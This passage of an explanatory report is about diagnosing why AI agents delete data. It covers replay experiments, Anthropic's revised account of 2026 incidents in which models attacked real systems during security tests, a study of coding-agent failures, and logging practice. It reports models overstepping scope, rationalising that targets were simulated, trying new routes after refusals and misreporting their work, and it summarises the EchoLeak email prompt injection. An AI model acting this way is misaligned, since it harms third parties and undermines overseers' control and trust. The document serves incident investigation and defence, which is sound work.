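Correcting a fact is a more specific test than narrowing the verb or restating the ban. If the agent deletes the volume as often with the correct label as without it, the agent's false belief did not cause the deletion. If the correct label and the narrower verb each prevent most deletions, the loss probably happened only because both errors were present, as seems to be true of the PocketOS deletion.

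Any added text can also affect a model, whatever the text's content, so a replay needs a control such as Wang and colleagues' neutral note.

### What 50 runs can prove

Suppose an agent deleted a folder of reports after a user asked it to "clean up" a project. An investigator re-runs the session 50 times with the original wording and 50 times with a narrower verb. The agent deletes the reports in 30 runs with the original wording and in 6 with the narrower verb.

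- **Rates:** 30/50 = 0.60 and 6/50 = 0.12
- **Difference:** 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48
- **Standard error:** √(0.60 × 0.40/50 + 0.12 × 0.88/50) ≈ 0.083
- **95% interval:** 0.48 ± 1.96 × 0.083, or about 0.32 to 0.64

The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary if the investigator repeated the whole experiment. Here the interval is far from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In this session, with this model and harness, the broad wording makes the deletion much more likely.

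These rates show that the original wording makes deletion more likely, but not that it caused the one real deletion. The agent also deleted the reports in 12% of runs with the narrow wording, so the real deletion might have happened anyway. Out of 100 runs with the original wording, about 60 would end in deletion. At most 12 of those would still end in deletion with the narrow wording, so it would prevent at least 48, or 80%. The narrow wording would therefore probably have prevented the real deletion too, provided the replay closely matches the real case.

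Smaller effects take more runs to detect. If the rates were 60% and 50%, the interval with 50 runs of each version would be about −0.09 to 0.29, which includes zero. With the same rates, it would take about 190 runs of each version for the interval to exclude zero. An investigator who tries many changes will also find one that seems to work by luck, so it is best to decide which changes to test before starting the runs.

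### Anthropic's two diagnoses of the same incidents

Replays were one reason Anthropic changed its explanation of the 2026 incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. These were intrusions rather than deletions, but the company had to choose between similar diagnoses.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, attributes the incidents mainly to the test environment. The operator had told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The models therefore mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. Anthropic called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In this report's terms, the models acted on a false picture that came from the operator's own prompt.

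Some details in the July account already fitted this diagnosis badly. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the company's preliminary findings as of 31 August, which included motivated reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic had not yet established whether the models knowingly disregarded the evidence.

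Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) confirmed that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had kept trying to solve their task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic said that in July it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had inferred the models' beliefs from what they wrote. It conceded that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Since July, it had questioned the models at different points in the saved sessions, examined their internal activity and run replays with specific changes.

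| Model | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | It wrote that they might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but acted against them as often as before, in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never took the original action, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
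| Internal research model | Made the real company look fictitious | It stopped in 0% of replays, down from 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Inserted a thought that the environment was real | It stopped in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was real | It acted against the company in 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It acted in 23%, almost always by only reading |
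| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note that prohibited access | It acted in 0% |

The results for Opus 4.7 show how two changes to a replay can help tell two diagnoses apart. More evidence that the company was real changed the model's behavior little, but evidence about permission changed it a lot. Opus 4.7 was therefore mistaken mainly about what the task allowed, which is closer to a broad reading than to a false picture. The evidence that the company was real may still have had some effect. The published percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition, which would give a 95% interval for the difference of about −17 to 21 percentage points.

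Evidence that the systems might be real changed what Mythos 5 wrote, but it still took the same action until the evidence was conclusive. Under Peng and colleagues' test, a mistaken belief explains an action only if correcting the belief changes the action. Mythos 5's willingness to act when the systems might be real therefore explains more than its stated belief that they were simulated.

A single run can be misleading. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the internal research model had recognised a real company and stopped. But when Anthropic replayed the session from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. Inserting a neutral sentence into its reasoning raised the rate to 14%, so even text without an opinion about the environment may have had some effect.

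Anthropic also tested reminders that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. A ban restated just before a deletion will therefore tend to look more effective than the same ban given earlier in the session. To find out whether the user's original ban should have worked, the investigator has to test it at the point in the session where the user gave it.

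### When a false belief suits the task

A false belief such as "this is only staging" may itself need explaining. The agent may have believed a misleading label, or it may have decided this was staging because that allowed it to finish the job.

Anthropic looked for the second pattern by showing each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly described only 1% that way and had called 72% part of the simulation. It had not addressed whether the rest were real or simulated.

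This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies did not see the operator's earlier statement that there was no internet access, which gives a reader who trusts the operator good reason to interpret ambiguous evidence as simulated. Anthropic also asked the copies directly, while the original model's view is known only from what it happened to write. A fairer test would also give the copies the operator's instructions.

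The timing is better evidence. Anthropic paused the saved session at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. The rate later fell almost to zero, although signs that the systems were real kept accumulating. It then rose to around 30% after a compaction, which suggests that the earlier conversation had helped sustain the belief that the systems were not real.

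Anthropic also replayed the internal research model's run with an added option to give up without a penalty. The model could not finish the exercise as intended because its target had gone offline. When the replays started from the point where it found the target offline, it gave up within four turns every time. When they started later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them. The added option did not change the evidence about the internet, so the pressure to finish presumably contributed to what the model did next in the original run.

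Habit may also have played a part. Many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Anthropic found no single root cause, but a version of Mythos 5 trained with more exercises on respecting boundaries scored 2.8 on average for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity and found only weak hints that they doubted what they wrote.

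An investigator can adapt the test to a deleted database by writing two versions of the session with identical evidence about the database. In one version, the agent has to delete the database to finish its task. In the other, it has a working password and no reason to delete anything. The investigator then asks copies of the agent in each version, without tools, which environment the database belongs to. If they answer "staging" much more often when the task requires the deletion, the agent's belief depends partly on the task.

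The agent would still have had a false belief when it deleted the data, but the remedy would be different. A clearer label should help an agent that was simply misinformed. An agent that believes what suits its task may explain the label away, so it needs permission to stop when the task is impossible, or a barrier that blocks the deletion whatever the agent believes.

### Newer models and outside reviews

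Anthropic also built new scenarios to see how other models would behave. One set re-enacted the security tests, with tasks that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Another used software engineering, data engineering and operations tasks that a model could finish only by testing or crossing the boundary of its isolated environment.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security scenarios | Attempt to cross the boundary in the coding scenarios |
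|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of these models in both sets, but Anthropic's own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary more often in the coding scenarios. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another model ran the scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour.

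AISI (2026) reached similar conclusions about a separate incident in July, when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against people who had nothing to do with its test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, so the misconfiguration that Anthropic blamed in July cannot explain this incident.

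*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replicated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model writes that it is in a simulation, which directly challenges the kind of explanation Anthropic gave in July.

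According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed to the newer models' better results, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff. A related METR paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is based only on the company's August risk report, so it cannot confirm or refute the diagnosis Anthropic published in September.

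### When a replay is impossible or misleading

Most people who lose data to an agent cannot replay the incident as Anthropic did. The vendor may have retired the model or changed the harness, and a replay also needs the saved context. A newer model is a poor substitute. Mythos 5 declined to proceed in only about 23% of replays from the point where it committed to its plan, while Opus 5 declined in every replay from that point. Replaying the incident with Opus 5 would have made it look nearly impossible.

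How two models rank can also depend on which session is replayed. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and Opus 5 the internal research model's session, Mythos 5 declined in about 38% of replays and Opus 5 in almost none. Both were continuing another model's work, so these rates may not reflect what they would do after their own earlier steps.

The environment may be missing too, since the deletion destroyed part of it. A backup from the previous night may lack the file that misled the agent. For replays of several steps, Anthropic used a Claude model to invent tool results. In a deletion case, an invented directory listing could reveal or conceal the fact in dispute. If the context survives, the investigator can still replay a single step, because the model can generate its next command without a working system. But this won't show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake later.

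An agent may suspect that even a good copy is a test, which could make it more careful, as AISI fears, or less careful. In Anthropic's security scenarios, whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had written that the environment or the people in it were fake. An agent that notices a database is a disposable copy may likewise delete it freely, correctly believing that nobody will miss the data. The investigator should keep the original names, dates and file sizes in the copy, and check the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests.

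Comparing two versions of a replay reduces this problem, because the agent may be equally suspicious in both. But the change between versions can itself arouse suspicion. For example, a label reading "LIVE PRODUCTION, DO NOT DELETE" may look like part of a test if no such label normally appears there. If the agent then leaves the database alone, the investigator can't tell whether it did so because it learned that the database was in production or because it guessed that someone was watching. It is better to give the agent the correct information in a form the real system would have used, such as an ordinary environment field in the volume's listing.

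## What has to be recorded

The losses at PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club remain partly unexplained because nobody has published a transcript or system log from the time of the deletions. Publishing the conversation alone might not have helped much, because a conversation log usually contains what the user and the agent wrote to each other but leaves out much of what the agent received and did.

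### What a conversation log cannot show

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding-agent sessions from 1,639 repositories. The sessions ran from September 2024 to April 2026, and the developers had all made their logs public. GPT-5.4 searched the logs for episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. It found 29,896 candidates and, in a second pass, kept the 16,118 that the quoted messages supported. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

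GPT-5.4 then gave each episode one or two causes. The last column below matches its labels with the five causes of data loss.

| Cause in the study | Meaning | Share of episodes | Closest of the five causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure | Did not follow a clear instruction, for no more specific reason that the log reveals | 36.49% | Ineffective prohibition, mechanism unknown |
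| Cannot determine | The log does not reveal the cause | 26.85% | None |
| Underspecified instruction | The request left room for interpretation | 15.36% | Broad reading |
| Premature action | Acted before looking at the state of the project | 11.11% | False picture |
| Scope overreach | Knew what the developer wanted and did more | 9.47% | Broad reading, or poor judgement |
| Context loss | Contradicted something settled earlier in the conversation | 4.30% | Ineffective prohibition or false picture |
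| Default-driven override | Followed its usual practice against a stated preference | 2.44% | Ineffective prohibition |

The shares add up to 106% because 6% of episodes have two causes. The study has no label for injected instructions, and it treats a malformed command as a symptom, not a cause.

"Instruction-following failure" is a catch-all label. A log can show that the agent didn't follow a developer's instruction, but not whether the instruction was still in the context when the agent acted. Any of the four ways a ban can fail could therefore be given this label. Episodes with this label or with no determinable cause make up as much as 63% of the total. The cause was most often unclear when the agent had written faulty code or misreported its own work. In nearly half of those episodes, identifying the cause depended on something outside the conversation, such as the state of the project.

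People also find it hard to agree on causes from this kind of evidence. Two researchers independently labelled 100 episodes. They agreed on the cause in 65 and on whether the conversation showed the problem being solved in 92. The reviewers in Zhao and colleagues' study agreed much better, but they had complete benchmark runs. The categories may also contribute to the disagreement. When GPT-5.4 relabelled 500 episodes, answering each question separately, its causes matched its earlier ones in only 61%.

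In 58% of the 13,778 rejected candidates, the model had blamed the agent for something the chat log could not establish. Usually it claimed that the agent had not done some requested work, although many products show tool calls and file edits outside the chat. In other cases, the session had ended before the agent could finish, or the claim depended on project files missing from the log. An investigator could make the same mistake by concluding that an agent never made a backup because the chat doesn't mention one.

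Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, so the shares in the table describe everyday problems, not the causes of data loss. The count of 11 is also uncertain, because the model's severity labels matched the researchers' in 64% of the episodes they checked.

In one of the 11, a developer wanted to add passwordless login to an app that used Amazon Cognito, a service that stores user accounts. The agent made a change to the Terraform configuration that recreated the directory of accounts, and the developer complained that this had destroyed user data. A later change would have deleted the directory again. Tang and colleagues present this as a violated constraint caused by an instruction-following failure. But they also write that the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss was visible, so before the first loss there may have been no rule against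 deleting the directory. The agent may have expected Terraform to update the directory in place, which would make the first loss an execution fault. Terraform can list what it will destroy before it acts, so its output from the first change would be much better evidence than the argument that followed. Tang and colleagues conclude that closing such gaps requires richer records, such as snapshots of the project's state.

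### Tracing an incident back to its factors

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, ask what an investigator would need. They borrow from aviation and other fields where investigators follow an accident back through a chain of causes, and they sort the contributing factors into three groups:

- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions and the code of the harness.
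- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular use: how clear the task was, which tools the agent had, and what information it met, including planted text.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The term implies nothing about a human-like mind.

An injected instruction is a contextual factor, a false belief about the situation is an error of observation or understanding, and an execution fault is an error in acting. When an agent reads its task too broadly, the task was usually unclear and the agent also misinterpreted it. System factors can contribute to any of these, for example when the harness drops a prohibition while compacting the agent's context.

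The framework links these factors to three kinds of record: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Activity log items such as reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and timestamps can help identify factors in all three groups. User prompts and outside material such as web pages mainly reveal contextual factors, while system documentation and change logs mainly reveal system factors. To reconstruct the incident, investigators also need the exact version and settings, and sometimes access to the model itself.

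In their table, Ezell and colleagues link information about tools only to contextual factors, which is too narrow for deletions. Their own list of cognitive errors includes an agent structuring a request to a service incorrectly, and investigators can recognise that error only if they know what the service expects. In the PocketOS case, Railway's documentation of `volumeDelete` is part of the evidence on whether the command did more than the agent intended. Their list of what to keep about tools is more useful than the table, because it includes the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, and how the agent got access. In the PocketOS case, that would include the stray token.

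Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as their worked example. It is a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Labs reported in 2025. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions, and Copilot would then reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could establish from public information that the attacker's text had reached Copilot and that Copilot's filters had stopped neither the text nor the leak. They could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the e-mail as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning trace. To check whether Microsoft's repair was adequate, they would also need the documentation and change logs of its defences. EchoLeak exposed data rather than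 deleting it, but someone investigating a planted deletion command would need the same kinds of records.

### Records that separate the five causes

| Record | What it can confirm | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context at each step | A ban, a misleading fact or a planted passage reached the agent | An injected instruction, if the contexts are complete and contain no outsider's instruction |
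| Rule files and compaction summaries | A ban existed, or a summary dropped or weakened it | Loss of the ban through compaction, if the summary still states it |
| Reasoning trace | The agent took the request to cover the deletion, held a particular belief or considered a ban | Very little, because a trace can omit what influenced the agent |
| Literal command, working directory and expanded paths | An execution fault, if the paths go beyond the target the agent named | A badly written path, if they match that target |
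| Exit code and output | A false picture, if the command failed and the agent carried on as if it had worked | A silent failure, if the output contains an error |
| Snapshots before and after | An execution fault, if more disappeared than the agent named | A pure broad reading, if the real state contradicted the agent's picture |
| Process and provider logs | The agent's command did the damage | All five causes, if an unrelated program did it |
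| Source of each passage | An injected instruction, if an outsider planted the passage | An injected instruction, if the user or operator wrote everything the agent followed |
| Model and harness versions | A defect in the harness, if the loss occurs in only one version | Nothing alone, but a replay depends on them |

A broad reading is the hardest of the five causes to confirm because confirming it requires several of these records at once. If any of them is missing, another cause can't be ruled out.

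A harness stores the command as the model wrote it, not as the program received it after the shell replaced symbols such as `~`. Bash's `set -x` option prints each command after these replacements, but it doesn't follow links, so a script that deletes files through a junction (a link to another directory) would still look harmless. The record should therefore include both the expanded command and the actual path of every target after following links.

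An exit code is a number that a program returns when it finishes, usually zero for success. It takes almost no space to store and can settle questions that the printed output leaves open. In the Gemini CLI case, a nonzero exit code would show that the failed `mkdir` had reported its failure, and the model's context would show whether the harness had passed that report on.

A snapshot can be a list of every file's path, size, modification time and hash (a short digital fingerprint of its contents) rather than a full copy. The list is enough to establish what disappeared or changed, though not to restore it. For a database, the equivalent is a count of the rows in each table. If the agent works for hours, a comparison with a snapshot from the start of the session can mix the agent's damage with changes the user made, so it is better to take a snapshot just before each deletion.

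Investigators also have to match records from different programs. Matching them by time alone is unreliable, as in the June 2026 case. Each tool call in Claude Code has an ID that also appears in the exported records of that call. A database or cloud provider normally won't have this ID, so its log has to identify the agent another way. The simplest way is to give the agent an account or token that nobody else uses. If a developer and an agent share a token, the provider's log doesn't show which of them deleted the data.

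Process logs are also the only way to avoid blaming the wrong program, as in the report of a repository that was reset every ten minutes.

### The displayed chat and the context

A user who scrolls back through a session may see text that the model no longer has. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting* page advises users whose context keeps filling up to compact it with an instruction such as "keep only the plan and the diff" (a diff is a list of changes to the code). If an earlier command listed a database as production, that listing may still be on the user's screen after compaction but missing from the model's context. Someone who read only the chat would then think the agent had ignored clear evidence, when it no longer had that evidence.

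The context also contains text the user may never see, such as an instruction file, and a rule in that file can explain a deletion that makes no sense from the chat alone.

A saved transcript is better than the display, but it can still mislead because it records the session's history, while the context is what the model received at one step. The investigator has to work out which parts of the history were still in the context at that step. According to an unofficial description of Claude Code's transcripts by lin-guanguo, each message refers to the one before it, except for the first message and the first after a compaction. A missing reference later in the transcript therefore shows where a compaction happened. The description also lists the working directory, harness version and git branch as optional fields of each message. However, Anthropic treats the format as internal and changes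 it between versions, so a program written to read old transcripts may misread new ones.

The most direct evidence is a copy of each request that the harness sent to the model. Claude Code can save these copies, but doesn't by default. It can also report each compaction, with the approximate length of the context before and after. This report can show when a ban may have disappeared from the context, but it doesn't include the summary that the compaction produced. To check whether the summary kept the ban, the investigator needs the saved requests and responses.

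### Logs the agent cannot erase

Claude Code keeps its transcripts in the `.claude` folder in the user's home directory. The December 2025 command that ended in `~/` therefore targeted the agent's own transcripts as well as the user's documents. Some record of that command survived, but in a similar case it may not.

Local logs are also easy to change. An agent that can run shell commands can normally edit or delete any file its user owns, and an attacker who plants instructions could have it delete the transcript as its final step.

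So the most important records should go to another machine as the agent works, through an account that can add records but not change or delete existing ones. Claude Code can send its records through OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for exporting logs, to a collector that the customer runs. It doesn't pass its OpenTelemetry settings, which include the collector's address and any credentials, to the commands an agent runs. But an agent might still find a credential in a settings file, as the PocketOS agent found its token.

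Two other details could leave an organisation with fewer records than it expects. A repository's settings can switch off the export unless an administrator or the person starting Claude Code has set it elsewhere. Claude Code can also write complete requests to a folder, but that folder may be on the computer where Claude Code is running, so another program has to copy the files to a different one.

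A remote log of the agent's activity can still be wrong or incomplete if the harness that reports to it has a defect or an attacker has altered it. Logs from the database or cloud provider are more independent, and an agent usually cannot access them unless its token allows it. They can confirm which deletion requests arrived, but not why the agent made them.

### What Claude Code saves by default

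Claude Code can record several of the items in the table above without any setup by the user. According to Anthropic, anything that passes through a tool goes into the transcript, including file contents and command output. The transcript can also contain the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the instruction files that Claude Code loaded.

These files normally last 30 days. Willison (2025), a programmer with 379 megabytes of them, called this a "nasty default" and recommended setting the period to 99,999 days. Newer versions keep desktop app sessions indefinitely unless the user or an administrator sets a limit. Users can also shorten the period to one day, turn off transcripts, or delete everything saved for a project with `claude purge`.

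Claude Code deletes old files, including transcripts, in the background while someone is using it. If nobody starts it, they stay on the disk. A user who discovers a loss after 35 days may still have the transcript, but could lose it by opening Claude Code to ask what happened. Copying the `.claude` folder first would preserve it.

Claude Code exports nothing to a customer's collector until someone turns this on. Even then, it leaves out most of the content. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page and a newer version of it describe the options that add it:

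| Option, off by default | What it adds | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | The text of the user's requests | None of the agent's commands or their results |
| Tool details | Shell commands, file paths and other arguments | Full commands, but other values only up to 512 characters each |
| Tool content | File contents and command output | 60 kilobytes per item by default, and no output from calls that raise an error |
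| Full requests and responses | Standing instructions, the whole conversation and tool results | 60 kilobytes by default, or complete if saved to files; never the reasoning |

The last option is the most useful for a diagnosis because it captures the context. But 60 kilobytes is only about 10,000 words, which a long session easily exceeds, so an investigator would want the complete files. Claude Code always removes the model's extended reasoning from these copies, so an organisation can have the exact context of every step and still lack the reasoning trace.

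The gap in the tool-content option matters because failed commands are especially important for finding out whether the agent had a false picture of the situation. The tool-details option partly fills the gap by adding the error message. It also adds to the exported records what the agent tried to run when the user or a permission rule refused. That could reveal that an agent was refused and then tried another way to delete the same data.

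Even without the content options, the export records whether each tool call succeeded, how long it took and where the permission came from. It can show whether a user approved a particular command or a setting approved it automatically. This can matter in a dispute about consent, because a user may honestly remember approving nothing.

Other products keep different records. Most of Tang and colleagues' sessions came from the logs of SpecStory, a tool for exporting chats with coding agents. These logs don't identify the model, and many early ones don't identify the agent either, so nobody could use them to set up a faithful replay. A team should check what its own agent saves before it needs the records, ideally by having the agent delete a worthless file and then trying to reconstruct the event.

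### Retention and privacy

Keeping complete records also creates security and privacy risks. Anthropic warns that transcripts are unencrypted and will include any passwords a tool reads from a file. An agent looking for a credential could then find one in an old transcript. Exporting transcripts creates a second copy, which more people may be able to read. Transcripts can also contain customers' personal data, unpublished code and remarks that employees did not expect anyone to keep.

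Local copies are still necessary even though the vendor keeps its own. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, the company keeps Claude Code data from business customers for 30 days. It keeps individual subscribers' data for 30 days, or for five years if they let Anthropic use the data to improve its models. Sending a report with the `/feedback` command also sends Anthropic the full conversation, which it keeps for five years. That could preserve a transcript the user is about to lose, but it also gives Anthropic all the code in it.

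Some business customers have a zero-retention contract, under which Anthropic stores no transcripts on its servers. According to an older version of Anthropic's *Data usage* page, the user's own computer may still hold sessions for up to 30 days. If the customer has also switched off local transcripts, the only records of a deletion may be the provider's log and the agent's last message on the screen. The customer may have good reasons for this, such as confidential client data, but should know that it is giving up most of the evidence of why the deletion happened.

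As a compromise, Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete activity logs for a default period, and longer when an incident needs investigation or when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account. Incident reports would contain redacted logs, and only investigators would see the rest. They also suggest limiting who can get zero-retention contracts, which could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. The argument for this limit is weaker for accidental deletions, because the customer is usually the victim and can decide whether to keep its own records.

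A customer could apply the same idea by keeping different records for different periods. It could keep commands, exit codes, file lists and version numbers for a year, because they take little space and are less sensitive than full contexts, although a command can contain a password. It could keep full contexts and reasoning traces in encrypted storage for 30 to 90 days, and copy them as soon as anyone reports a loss. Thirty days is enough for a deletion that stops a live service, because people notice it immediately. It may be too short for a deleted archive that nobody opens until the end of the quarter, or for a malicious rule that an agent saved in its memory months before acting on it.

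### Duties to report

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can do this. Its third draft, as quoted by Ezell and colleagues, called for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and a root-cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind those outputs. The final code of July 2025 kept the root-cause analysis.

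Most data loss falls outside this duty. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

PocketOS recovered its data within days, so its loss would probably not qualify. A permanent loss might qualify if a regulator considered destroying the records serious harm to property. A deletion that permanently disabled a power grid's control system would be much more likely to qualify.

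Even where the duty applies, a developer can analyse only what it or its customer has kept. Ezell and colleagues hoped regulators would set common standards for causal analysis, because the draft didn't explain how to do it or what information to use. After a smaller loss, the owner of the data has to rely on its own records and whatever the vendor agrees to share. The owner should ask quickly, since the vendor may delete its copy after 30 days.

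## A diagnosis worked through from start to finish

This incident is fictional, so its records can be more complete than those of any published case. A developer at a small ticket company wants only to get rid of leftovers from old test runs, and asks a coding agent to "clean up the test environment". A minute later the agent deletes a folder containing the live system's invoices. Months earlier, a colleague had set the billing service to store them there as a stopgap.

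The company has a transcript, a separate export of the chat messages, the operating system's process log, and lists of all files from before and after the deletion.

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Transcript | `ls /srv/test-env` lists `build`, `fixtures`, `invoices` and `tmp` |
| 10:02:30 | Transcript | The agent opens the setup guide of an outside software library; the record stops after 60 kilobytes |
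| 10:02:48 | Transcript | `ls -l /srv/test-env/invoices` lists 3,120 files owned by the account `billing-live`, the newest from that morning |
| 10:03:05 | Transcript | Reasoning trace: "Live billing writes to invoices, but the folder is part of the test environment, so it goes too" |
| 10:03:12 | Chat export | The agent announces that it will remove `build`, `invoices` and `tmp` |
| 10:03:20 | Process log | The agent's shell starts `rm -rf` with the full paths of those three folders; exit code 0 |
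| 10:03:21 | File lists | Those three folders are gone and nothing else has changed |

### The order of questions

The investigator first establishes what happened on the machine, because logs and file lists can determine that conclusively. The investigator then reads the agent's text, which can only suggest why it acted as it did.

1. Did the agent issue the command? Yes, the process log shows that the agent's shell started `rm`. If another program had started it, none of the five causes would apply.
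2. Did the command do what the agent meant? Yes, the missing folders are exactly the ones it had announced. If anything else had disappeared, the investigator would run the command without the model in a copy of the system.
3. Was the agent's picture of the environment true? Apparently. It noted that the invoices came from the live system, and they did. But it may have wrongly assumed that another copy existed.
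4. Was a ban in the context? No. The messages, the project's rule file and the harness's standing instructions contain none, and the session was too short for compaction.
5. Did text from someone else call for the deletion? Nothing in the surviving text does, but part of the setup guide is missing.
6. What reading of the request remains? The agent took "the test environment" to mean everything in the folder of that name, including files that the live system used.

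The investigator should answer all six questions even if an early answer reveals a fault, because there may be another one. *RoboDx* (2026) tested four AI models on diagnosing faults in robot software. When two faults had combined, no model named the cause in more than 5 of 50 cases. Their instructions had not mentioned that a cause could consist of two faults. When given a table of the results each possible cause would produce, every model solved at least 48. The models had enough observations without the table, but they had not worked out what each possible cause would produce.

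### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule uses a similar table to calculate how strongly the evidence supports each cause. It needs a prior for each cause, which is the probability of that cause before the investigator looks at the records of this case. It also needs likelihoods, each of which is the probability of a particular finding if a given cause is the true one. The priors and likelihoods here are made up for illustration.

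The calculation uses three findings: the deleted paths match the agent's plan, the agent had seen and noted the live data, and the context contained no ban.

| Cause | Prior | Paths match plan | Live data noted | No ban | Result with all three | Result without the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad reading | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 80% | 50% |
| False picture | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 6% | 39% |
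| Execution fault | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3% | 3% |
| Ineffective prohibition | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1% | 1% |
| Injected instruction | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 9% | 7% |

In an imagined set of 1,000 deletions, a broad reading caused 300. The paths match the plan in 270 of those (90%). The agent also noted the live data in 135 of the 270 (50%), and there was no ban in 108 of the 135 (80%). Applying the same steps to the other causes leaves about 8 false pictures, 4 execution faults, 1 ineffective prohibition and 13 injected instructions. About 135 of the 1,000 deletions would therefore produce all three findings, and 108 of those (80%) were caused by broad readings.

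The general formula is:

P(cause | findings) = P(cause) × P(findings | cause) ÷ the sum of these products for all causes

The agent's note that the invoices were live is the main reason a broad reading is so much more probable than a false picture. An agent that reads a request broadly may or may not mention live data, so the note's likelihood under a broad reading is 0.5. An agent with a false picture would rarely write that the invoices were live, so the likelihood is only 0.05, which allows for an agent that knew they were live but wrongly thought there was a copy.

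That 0.05 is the probability of the note if the agent had a false picture. The calculation puts the probability of a false picture given the note at 6%, and the two numbers are close only by coincidence. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, calls mistaking one probability for the other the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy.

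The probability of an injected instruction rises from a prior of 5% to 9%, because none of the three findings is strong evidence against it. The investigator could test this further by obtaining the missing part of the setup guide. Suppose the full guide contains nothing that calls for a deletion. If that result has a probability of 0.05 after an injection and 0.95 otherwise, the probability of an injection falls to about 0.5% and that of a broad reading rises to 88%.

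### If the transcript is lost

Now suppose that nobody needs the invoices until the end of the quarter, so nobody notices the loss until then. Zhong and colleagues found late discovery in 10% of the reports that describe when the user noticed the harm. By the end of the quarter, the harness has deleted the transcript. The other records still show what the agent planned and deleted, and the rule file and messages still contain no ban. But without the transcript, nobody can tell whether the agent had noticed the live data.

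Without that finding, about 432 of the 1,000 imaginary deletions fit the evidence. Of these, 216 (50%) are broad readings and 168 (39%) are false pictures. The findings are now only 1.3 times as probable under a broad reading as under a false picture, compared with about 13 times with the transcript. On the Regulator's scale, a ratio between 1 and 3 doesn't help to decide between two explanations, so losing the transcript turns a fairly clear diagnosis into a doubtful one.

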